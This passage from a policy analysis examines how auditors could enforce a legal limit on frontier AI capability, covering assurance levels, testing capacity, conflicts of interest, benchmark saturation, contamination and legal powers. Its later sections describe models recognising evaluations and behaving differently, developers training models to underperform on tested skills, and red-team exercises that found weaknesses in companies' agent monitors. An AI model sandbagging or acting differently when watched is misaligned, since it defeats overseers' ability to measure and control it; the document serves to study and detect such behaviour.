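
Auditors need more than a model's hash to check that a company is using the model it submitted, because the hash doesn't show what is running on the company's servers. Brundage and colleagues suggest building a statistical signature for each model. For example, auditors could send the same questions to the tested model and the one in use, then compare how often each gives particular answers. A certificate should also state which tools the model may use and how much computation it may spend per answer, and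 should lapse if the company materially changes either.

To elicit a model's capabilities properly, auditors need a version without safety filters, permission to train it further and a large computing budget. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Auditors also need private test questions and ways to detect sandbagging, and a company that can watch the tests could undermine both.

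### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence outsiders can place in the result. The levels differ mainly in time and access. With black-box access, auditors can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model works and how the company built it, and white-box access lets them see everything, including the weights.

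| Level | Access | Time | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box use of several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Typically a few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; hidden models; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Gray-box access; samples of training logs; compute records; staff interviews | At least several months | Carelessness; selective reporting; a product that differs from the tested model | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
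| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; detailed compute accounts; authority to examine anything | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

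AAL-2 auditors could confirm that a company uses the model they tested, and could do much of the elicitation. But they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. That assumption is weakest when a company has a model slightly over the limit, because it might have to lock away a product worth billions. A binding limit therefore needs AAL-3, at least for finding undisclosed models.

Enforcing a limit doesn't require everything in AAL-3. Auditors at that level also examine a company's safety culture, security and major decisions, most of which have no effect on a benchmark score. Auditors who only had to enforce a limit could concentrate on models and compute. An agreement between rival countries would probably need AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues describe as "treaty-grade", because each side would expect the other to cheat.

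The methods for the higher levels aren't ready. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A government that adopted a limit now would have to start with AAL-2 and add compute accounts of the kind Larsen and Dean propose, and it would catch careless companies more reliably than dishonest ones.

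Deep access also creates a risk of theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, for publicly available models, and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believed that they had reached no sensitive information, but an auditor with access to the unreleased models of several companies would be a much more valuable target. To reduce the risk, auditors could work on the developer's premises or on computers that the developer monitors. A better arrangement would hide the weights from the auditors and the test questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried OpenMined's software for this on secure chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

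### Testing capacity in late 2026

Most testers have far less access than AAL-3 would require. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that the time some testers had to study a model before release had fallen from weeks to days. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage cap. Under a capability limit, a score from such a test could be too low because the testers ran out of time or attempts.

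Harder tests are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal, the head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a tougher version of a popular hacking benchmark. In the test, models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said building it responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Fifty flaws would cost $2.5 million to $5 million.

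Testing just before release is also too late to enforce a limit on internal use. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, can start earlier. They might hear about a new model before the company submits it, notice that researchers have switched to it and ask what a large computing job is for.

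Amodei says that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November 2026, and he wants the law to require them at other companies too. METR has tried short versions of this. In March, it reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October, it reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI, which one of its employees carried out with one from the research group Redwood Research. Both exercises found several previously unknown weaknesses in the companies' defences. They tested monitoring rather than capability, but they show how much one or two people with good access can find.

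METR has also seen unpublished material. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and information about how the companies used them (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). For a review of one Anthropic report, it read a draft of an internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the report's public version. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

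Demand for auditors is about to rise. On December 3, 2026, the White House published deadlines that its AI task force had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by December 31 each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have independent board committees meet to review compliance. The promises are voluntary and include no deadline for the audits themselves.

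The main testing organisations differ greatly in resources:

| Organisation | Money | Staff and experience | Ties that could affect independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR (US non-profit) | About $71 million in commitments raised in six months | Tests before release, reviews of company reports, work inside companies | Large amounts of free model use |
| UK AI Security Institute | Roughly $80 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | Part of the government; several leaders from AI companies |
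| US Commerce Department's testing centre | $10 million a year | More than 40 evaluations | Informal reporting to the White House |

METR announced the total committed to it in August 2026. The commitments are large by METR's standards, though they aren't an annual budget. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

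The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) has a budget of $10 million, compared with about $80 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Next Web reports that CAISSI has nevertheless tested unreleased models, often in versions with weaker safeguards. The UK institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and, in a job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, describes itself as the largest and best-funded team working on advanced AI risks.

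### An estimate of the staff required

The estimate below is illustrative. It assumes that each full-time tester works 45 weeks a year:

testers = developers × tests per developer per year × person-weeks per test / 45

If five developers each have 12 tests a year, and each test takes 12 person-weeks (four people for three weeks, for example), the work comes to 720 person-weeks a year, or 16 full-time testers.

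Real figures exist for some of these inputs. Six companies accepted the White House deadlines. If auditors retested a developer's leading model after every gain of one index point, they would run about 14 tests a year at the ECI's recent trend, or 29 at the faster rate that dprkay cites for Anthropic. METR's exercise at OpenAI took two people three weeks (6 person-weeks), and the one at Anthropic took half as much staff time.

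| Assumptions | Developers | Tests a year each | Person-weeks per test | Full-time testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Companies with White House deadlines | 6 | 12 | 12 | 19 |
| One test per index point, recent trend | 6 | 14 | 12 | 22 |
| One test per index point, faster trend | 6 | 29 | 12 | 46 |
| Faster trend, shorter tests | 6 | 29 | 6 | 23 |
| A new model every week | 6 | 52 | 12 | 83 |
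| Weekly models, very short tests | 6 | 52 | 3 | 21 |

Auditors could keep up with faster releases if each test took less work. Benchmark runs are already mostly automatic, and AI could take over more of the analysis. But people would still have to investigate odd results, and short tests are more likely to miss abilities that take skill to bring out.

Annual totals also don't show the effect of deadlines. Three people can finish a 12 person-week test in a month, but if the developer allows only one week, the test needs 12 people, assuming they can divide the work. If three developers finished models in the same week and each allowed one week for testing, the tests would need 36 people, more than twice the original team of 16.

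An agency would also need spare testers and people for other work. The second row of the table has six developers and 19 testers. To keep models from waiting, the agency might plan for its testers to be busy only two-thirds of the time, which would raise their number to 29. If building new tests took as much work as running them, it would need another 19 people. Two embedded evaluators at each company would add 12, for a total of 60. That is more than half the technical staff of the UK institute, which already has other work.

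At an assumed $400,000 per person, including overheads, the agency would cost $24 million a year, more than double CAISSI's entire budget. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit could cost several million dollars a year. Auditing six developers at $4 million each would also cost $24 million. They put a single AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000, so 72 of them a year would cost about $22 million to $43 million. Continuous access may therefore cost no more than a long series of brief visits, and auditors would learn much more from it.

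These sums are small for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. Finding 60 qualified people quickly would probably be harder than raising the money, especially if developers were recruiting from the same small group.

### Government evaluators, private auditors or both

Government evaluators don't depend on developers for their income and can use classified information about weapons or foreign hackers, but they do depend on politicians. ABC News reports that CAISI's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could lead officials to change or suppress findings. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to transfer three of the centre's senior officials there. The centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. The White House forced out one director, a former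 Anthropic researcher, after four days. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, but an auditor that must sometimes rule against powerful companies also needs protection from its own government.

Private auditors can often hire faster and pay more. Several firms could also compete to develop better tests, and if one performed badly, others could replace it. But private auditors may fear losing business if they give an unwelcome verdict. Too much competition would make this worse, because a developer could look for the most lenient firm.

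A mix of private and government oversight would work best. Licensed private auditors could run most of the tests, while a government agency could choose the methods, assign the auditors and make the final decision on each model. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would set standards and inspect audits, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

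The agency could also repeat a random tenth of the tests. With 72 tests a year, that would take about two full-time testers. If repeating a test always exposed a false result, the agency would have only a 10% chance of catching an auditor who falsified one result, but a 65% chance of catching one who falsified ten. It should repeat every test with a score close to the limit, because a small distortion there could change the decision.

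### Payment and conflicts of interest

Under the White House agreement, companies hire their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that this arrangement has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may expect a favourable finding to bring more work. For AAL-3, they say the money must come from someone other than the audited company. A government could instead charge every developer a fee and use the money to pay auditors chosen by the government.

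Auditing rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. That limit would be hard to apply here. A specialist that earned all its income from auditing the six companies, in equal shares, would get about 17% from each. To bring every client below 10%, it would have to earn more than 40% of its income elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold.

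METR avoids the problem by accepting no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office, and it acknowledges using significant amounts of free computation from AI companies. This help is valuable when a thorough test is expensive, and a company could withdraw it. A law could remove this source of pressure by requiring developers to provide whatever computation auditors need.

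Many of the best-qualified testers have worked for developers or own shares in them. The UK institute's chief technology officer once led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist has led research teams at AI companies. Banning such people would exclude much of the available expertise. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to hold direct shares in the company they audit and would require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They also recommend a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, although a recent employee might still do a narrow technical task under someone else's direction.

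Under a capability limit, owning shares in a competitor is also a conflict of interest, because a ruling that blocks one company's model could raise the value of its rivals. Evaluators embedded in a company may grow reluctant to rule against people they work beside every day. A regulator could rotate them between companies, but some of their knowledge of each company would be lost.

### Access that a company cannot withdraw

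Most outside testing of frontier models still depends on the developer's consent. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. Government testers at CAISI also rely on agreements with companies, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that signed in May. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the June order, which covers models with strong hacking abilities, gives officials no power to approve or block a launch.

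A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's August proposal said that if access were voluntary under a limit, a company might cooperate while the findings had little effect on it, then restrict the auditors once they were about to constrain its training. Another reader noted that companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report could remove findings and withdraw from the project, and contrasted this with bank supervision. Bank examiners have a legal right of access, so they can arrive unannounced and a bank can't realistically turn them away.

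Auditors of a capability limit would need the same right to enter offices and data centres, question staff and inspect any model or computing record. Developers would need some protection in return. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in draft findings and take disputes to arbitration, as long as this didn't delay the audit. Under a capability limit, any disputed model should stay locked until the arbitrator decides, because otherwise a company could keep using a forbidden model by prolonging the dispute.

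## Why test scores can mislead and how to guard against it

High scores currently help developers attract customers, investors and staff. Under a capability limit, a developer whose model is close to the limit gains from a low score. Most research on misleading scores deals with inflated ones, so auditors can't use its methods without adapting them.

Developers currently have an incentive to publish only their best scores. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of Meta, which reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers, and published only the strongest. Selecting a version by its score is misleading even if all the versions are equally good. If each score had a standard error of 2 points, the best of 27 would on average be about 4 points too high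 and the worst about 4 points too low. A developer trying to stay under a capability limit could submit the lowest-scoring version, so auditors should choose which version to test.

The usual check for inflated scores compares a model's results on old questions, which it may have memorised, with its results on new ones. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones, which suggested memorisation. Few researchers today would worry if a model did unexpectedly badly on the older problems, but auditors of a capability limit should.

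The reversal is only partial, because companies would still want to sell strong models and customers would still publish their own comparisons. A model that did well in those comparisons but badly in audits would attract attention.

### When tests become too easy

To enforce a limit, auditors need an upper bound on a model's ability, which they can get only from tasks the model fails. Suppose a model solves all 50 tasks on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.15 on the ECI's scale. By the index's formula, auditors can be 95% confident that the model's capability is at least 159. But a model at 175 or 200 would probably have produced the same result, so auditors can't tell from this test whether the model is under a limit of 170.

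METR's researchers warned during 2026 that tests able to set an upper bound were running out. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described this problem in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a time horizon of about 12 hours with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Models had nearly saturated the tasks, few tasks were very long, and METR had often guessed how long the long ones would take a person. The range extended 2.5 doublings above the estimate and 1.2 below it. At five index points per doubling, that is about 12 points of uncertainty above and 6 below, and a limit depends mainly on the uncertainty above.

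METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Timing three experts on each of 40 week-long tasks would also take 4,800 hours.

AI can't yet take over writing tests. As part of its time horizon update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

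When good tests are scarce, evaluators rely more on what the developer tells them. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on one task and on information Anthropic supplied in a questionnaire and an interview. Under a capability limit, a developer would know that a frank answer could stop it from using the model.

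Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a benchmark as an asset that loses value as models improve. In their model,

score = q + ξ + ε / B

where q is the AI model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias, ε is random noise and B is the benchmark's validity. If validity halves, the random error doubles. Validity is a weighted sum of how well each question separates the leading models:

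d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the capability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because the best models all solve much easier questions and all fail much harder ones. The last factor reduces the question's value as developers or models are exposed to it, with z running from 0 (no exposure) to 1 (full exposure).

Esposito and Zhang don't estimate how fast this happens, but the ECI's formula allows a rough estimate. In a logistic model, the information from a question is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of solving it. Suppose the best model solves a question with a slope of 0.15 half the time. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, the best model will solve it 89% of the time after one year and 98.5% after two. The question will provide 39% of its original information after one year and 6% after two.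 Auditors would then need about 17 such questions to get as much information as one provided originally.

Writing a new test may be expensive. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, because few people can write questions that the best models fail. Their data on more than a thousand professionals from micro1, a platform that recruits experts, show that people with this kind of judgement earn more. They also argue that private firms will invest too little in good tests, because most of the benefit goes to others. A government with a capability limit should therefore expect to pay for new tests for as long as the limit lasts.

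A benchmark can become less useful for measuring the best models while still ranking models well overall. In August 2026, *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, selected questions on which the models of the time would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. Seven weeks later, only 29 of 108 models were in that range, and the best scored 91.6%. Scores still spanned 91 percentage points, so the test easily separated most models. But a capability limit applies to the best models, and the top one had only about 8 points left to gain.

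### Linking old and new tests

When auditors replace an easy test, they also need to place the new results on the old scale, or a limit of 170 means little. They can link the two tests with anchors, which are either questions that appear in both or test-takers who sit both. AI models are practical anchors because, unlike most people, a stored model can take every version of a test. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models as anchors by comparing how the same ones perform on different sets of questions.

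Suppose two stored models score 150 and 160 on the index, and 40 and 60 on a new test's own scale. Each point on the new test is then worth half an index point:

index score = 130 + 0.5 × new score

A new model that scores 80 on the new test gets an index score of 170. But if the anchors' scores were slightly off and each test point was really worth 0.6 index points, the model's index score would be 173, assuming the midpoint between the anchors stayed the same. The error grows with distance from the anchors, and the models that matter most to a limit are usually more capable than any anchor.

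Errors of this size are realistic. METR tested seven models on both the original and revised versions of its time-horizon tasks. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) calculated that one doubling on the original version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the revised one, with a 95% range of 1.02 to 1.39. A comparison based on so few shared models can reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% distortion would take 23 to 31 shared models, or perhaps fewer if auditors chose them to cover a wide range of ability.

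*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) linked four quarters of the Duolingo English Test, each with tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test-takers. It discarded anchor questions that behaved unusually and recalculated the link for 200 plausible sets of question difficulties, so that uncertainty about the link carried through to the later results. The resulting difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data. AI auditors could use the same method, but they would have data from dozens of models instead of hundreds of thousands of people.

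Errors accumulate as auditors link more tests together. If each link has an independent standard error of e points, the total standard error after n links is e√n. For example, four links with standard errors of 1 point each give a total of 2 points. If every link is instead off by 1 point in the same direction, the total error is 4 points.

Distortions of the scale compound each time a new test is linked to an earlier one. If one point covers 5% more ability after each link, it covers 22% more after four. A limit that rises by 7 points a year would then allow as much progress as 8.5 points did at the start. To track this, auditors should compare new tests directly with the original ones where they can, and include the linking error in each model's margin.

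A link between two tests that works for easy tasks may also fail for hard ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Auditors who linked two tests using short tasks could misjudge a model on long ones.

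The rate of progress is easier to establish than the level of capability, but a limit depends on the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the time horizons by 2.3, which is about 6 index points in either direction. If the error affected all models equally, auditors could cancel it by measuring each new model against a stored one.

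For this to work, developers would have to keep old models in working order, and some of the anchors would have to be close to the limit. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) notes that a model outside the range of the anchor models may have too few questions near its level to be measured well. Its solution is to generate new questions at the edge of the model's ability and add them to the scale. This extends the scale upwards, but each extension again depends on the accuracy of the earlier ones.

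### Leaked questions and secret tests

Under a limit, contamination penalises the developer. Suppose a model would normally solve half of a 100-question benchmark, but 20 of the questions and their answers were in its training data. It should now solve about 60. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.10, that adds 4 index points, which is about seven months of permitted growth under a limit that rises by 7 points a year. Averaging over many benchmarks would reduce the effect of one leak, though Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their combined scale has most of the limitations of the benchmarks it uses.

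Developers would therefore have a reason, which they often lack today, to keep test questions out of their training data. They would also have a reason to blame contamination for any unwelcome score. Auditors could settle such a dispute by testing the model on new questions that nobody outside the audit had seen.

Keeping the questions secret would still matter even though leaks raise scores, because a developer that knows the questions also knows which skills the auditors are checking. Truong and colleagues cite economic models in which hiding part of the scoring rule makes people spread their effort over more tasks. The same logic should apply to a capability limit. A developer that didn't know which skills counted would have to weaken the model in all of them to be sure of a lower score, which would make the model much less valuable.

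Anyone can inspect a public test set, so outsiders can find faulty questions and repeat the results. Testers keep a private set hidden from developers. Truong and colleagues argue that private tests are hard to trust because outsiders can't verify the scores or tell whether a supposed test of general ability mostly measures something narrower. Private leaderboards may also disagree, and nobody can work out why. The organisation that runs the test may also have a conflict of interest. For example, Scale AI runs private leaderboards but also supplies training data to developers, whose models might score higher simply because the data resemble the test.

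One solution is to keep a test's content private but publish its design. The content includes the questions, answers and scoring thresholds. The design covers what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, works roughly like this. The College Board keeps current questions confidential but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US government's face-recognition tests also combine hidden data with public reports.

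*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues instead for publishing content. With results for each question, researchers can check whether each question works as intended, which they can't tell from an overall score. Esposito and Zhang reply that publishing a benchmark's procedures makes it more valid but publishing its questions makes it less valid. They favour a protected pool of questions that an independent body keeps renewing.

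Under a capability limit, a developer could lose the use of an expensive model because of questions it has never seen, so it would reasonably want someone to check them. An independent panel could inspect the questions during an appeal, and auditors could publish each set after retiring it. Published questions would no longer be safe to use as anchors, which is another reason to rely on stored models instead.

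Test questions are also harder to keep secret than in an exam hall. When auditors test a model through the developer's servers, the developer could keep a copy of every question. If auditors test a developer's models 14 times a year, with 200 new questions each time, they need 2,800 questions a year. At an assumed $1,000 per question, that would cost $2.8 million, though the same questions could be used to test several developers' models. Auditors would need fewer new questions if they ran the tests on secure computers that the developer can't observe.

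Auditors can also compare a model's scores on public and private questions. In a 2025 call for research proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended measuring this gap. A higher public score suggests contamination, while a higher private score may mean that someone has lowered the model's performance on the public questions. The comparison requires large tests, because with 200 questions in each set and a model that solves about half of them, chance alone often produces a gap of 5 percentage points. At that size, only a gap of at least about 10 points would be good evidence of a problem.

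### Low scores on purpose and by accident

A low score on a private test can still understate what a model can do. The most innocent explanation is weak elicitation, in which testers lack the time, tools or skill to bring out the model's full ability. If that is the cause, auditors would expect scores on many tests to rise when they improve the tools or allow more attempts.

A developer could also deliberately train a model to do worse on the skills it expects auditors to test. The model's scores would then probably be uneven. Suppose a model scores 172 on most tests, which implies it should solve 60% of a programming benchmark, but it solves only 35%. On a 100-question test, chance would almost never produce such a gap. The gap could still reflect a real weakness, because models do have different strengths, so auditors should also test related skills that the developer had less reason to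 expect them to test.

In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy listed the main uncertainties here as open research questions: how easily a developer could change a model's performance on one test without detection, whether the change would spread to other tests, and whether further training could reliably correct for sandbagging. The answers matter a great deal to a capability limit because further training is among the auditors' best tools.

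Finally, the model may recognise a test and underperform without the developer knowing. Models now commonly recognise tests. In a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within months.

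Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between recognising tests and behaving differently in open models, although it examined behaviour in depth in just one model. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that the company reported little about the size or direction of the effect.

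A model's belief about a test's purpose may affect its score more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its performance substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. Under a capability limit, models might learn the purpose of the official tests from public discussion of the law.

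A smaller and very tentative experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), found a sharp difference between two versions of one model. It gave models a task they could finish by taking an improper shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a sentence revealed that the task belonged to a benchmark. Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. Taking fewer shortcuts could lower a benchmark score even if the model were trying to be honest, because shortcuts sometimes earn points.

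Most of this evidence concerns models' behaviour in safety tests, and it doesn't show that current models hide their ability on benchmarks. A model will usually recognise a benchmark, since a list of mathematics problems with a required answer format looks like an exam. Auditors need to find out whether the model tries less hard as a result. They could give it equally difficult problems in an obvious test and in ordinary work, and compare the results. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how recognisable a test is, which could help auditors choose less obvious ones.

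Sometimes auditors will have to report that they can't give a score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's output so often mentioned that it was being tested. A law would need a rule for such cases. Keeping the model locked until auditors can measure it would give the developer a reason to help them, but it could hold back a harmless model for a long time.

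### Safeguards and their weaknesses

| Problem | Main safeguard | How the safeguard can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tests become too easy | Permanent funding for harder tests | Few people can write them, and models may improve faster |
| Errors build up between tests | Stored models that take every test | Old models may fail nearly all the hard questions |
| Questions leak | Secret questions that auditors replace regularly | Outsiders can't check the questions, and each use may expose them |
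| Elicitation is weak | Auditors' own tools, computing power and further training | It costs more and may still miss some ability |
| A developer lowers tested skills | Comparison with other skills, compute and real use | Honest models also have uneven strengths |
| A model recognises the test | Realistic tasks and comparison with ordinary work | Success in ordinary work is hard to grade |
| Staff hide evidence | Whistleblower protection and penalties for concealment | Few people may know, and nobody may know if the model alone is responsible |

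Further training is informative only if auditors can tell hidden ability from new learning. They could give the same training to an older model whose ability they know well. If the older model gained 2 points and the new one gained 9, the new model probably had ability that the first test missed. But a model that learns faster could show the same gain, so auditors should also check how quickly the gain appeared and whether it extended to skills outside the training.

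Auditors can also compare a model's score with the score its training compute would predict. But training runs sometimes fail, and the forecast relies on smaller runs that the developer supplies. Outsiders can rarely make the comparison. Costa found no public estimate of training compute for 19 of 27 closed models, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample, so auditors would need the company's own records.

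Records of real use are harder for a developer to explain away. If a company's researchers keep giving their most difficult work to a model that supposedly scores below its predecessor, auditors should ask why. They could also sample completed tasks and estimate how often a model with the official score would have succeeded. People correct and assist models as they work, so auditors would have to determine how much of the success was due to the model.

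Because each of these checks can raise a false alarm, a single warning shouldn't lead to a penalty. Suppose one model in 20 has hidden ability, and a check flags 80% of those models but also 10% of the others. Only about 30% of the flagged models would have hidden ability. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also flagged a model, the probability would rise to 77%, and a third would raise it to 96%. Real checks are less independent, since a model with unusual strengths but no hidden ability could fail several of them.

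Employees may have evidence that no test can provide. Deliberately lowering a model's skills takes data, code and computing jobs, so several people would normally know about it. Whistleblower protection makes it more likely that one of them will report it, and riskier for managers to propose it. This protection will become less effective if AI agents do more of the work and fewer people see the details. It also can't reveal a model that underperforms without anyone's knowledge.

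Developers should be fined for concealing a model's hidden ability, as they would be for any other breach of the limit, but not for reporting it honestly. A reported model would still have to stay locked until auditors could measure it properly.

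## The legal powers a limit would need

Auditors can search a data centre or keep a model locked against its owner's wishes only if a law allows it. To support a capability limit, the law would have to give the government five powers:

1. To define which developers and models the limit covers.
2. To compel access to models, records, buildings and staff.
3. To choose the measure of capability, or name the body that chooses it.
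4. To set the limit and change it later.
5. To stop and punish breaches.

Legal definitions of a frontier model usually start from training compute. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) summarises a July House bill that defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later substantial modifications. The bill covers a developer as soon as it starts such a training run. Its higher tiers depend on spending and count affiliates, so a company can't escape them by splitting itself up. A capability limit would need a broader definition, because better algorithms will let developers reach the same score with less compute. The law could also cover any model that scores close to the limit, for example within ten points.

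Surprise inspections raise a constitutional problem in the United States. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel registers without giving the owner a chance to object first. The Court allows an exception for closely regulated industries, but it listed only four: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Congress could try to add frontier AI by regulating it just as closely. Otherwise, it could give developers a quick hearing before a judge and let auditors seal the computers until then. The Court said police could guard a hotel register in much the same way while awaiting a hearing.

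An agency must also be able to change the limit. Under a House draft from June, the Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI) would only suggest updates to the legal definitions and report gaps in its powers. The Cato Institute notes that the draft's provisions would expire after three years. An agency with powers like these would need a new act of Congress for every unscheduled change to the limit.

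Penalties must exceed what a company would gain by breaking the rule. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill on mandatory federal testing would impose fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). At that minimum, a company could use an illegal model for a year for $365 million. Fines based on revenue deter large companies better. The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. Even then, the agency would need the power to order a model locked, because a company might decide the model was worth the fine.

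### Why the benchmark should stay out of the law

A benchmark and maximum score written into the law itself would soon stop working as a limit, although lawmakers might prefer this approach because everyone would know the rule. Suppose a law forbade models to score above 90% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. By the ECI's formula, that score corresponds to about 156 index points, so today's best models would be illegal. If Congress raised the maximum to 99%, the limit would be about 167 points, close to the current frontier. But the test would barely distinguish between models near or above that level. A model at 166 should score 98.7% and a much stronger one at 176 should score 99.8%, a difference of about one question in a hundred.

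Naming an index such as the ECI would avoid this problem but create another. If the law adopted the index as it stood when the law passed, auditors would have to keep using the old benchmarks. If it adopted every later version, new results could make a legal model illegal, as would have happened to Claude Fable 5.1 under a limit of 165.

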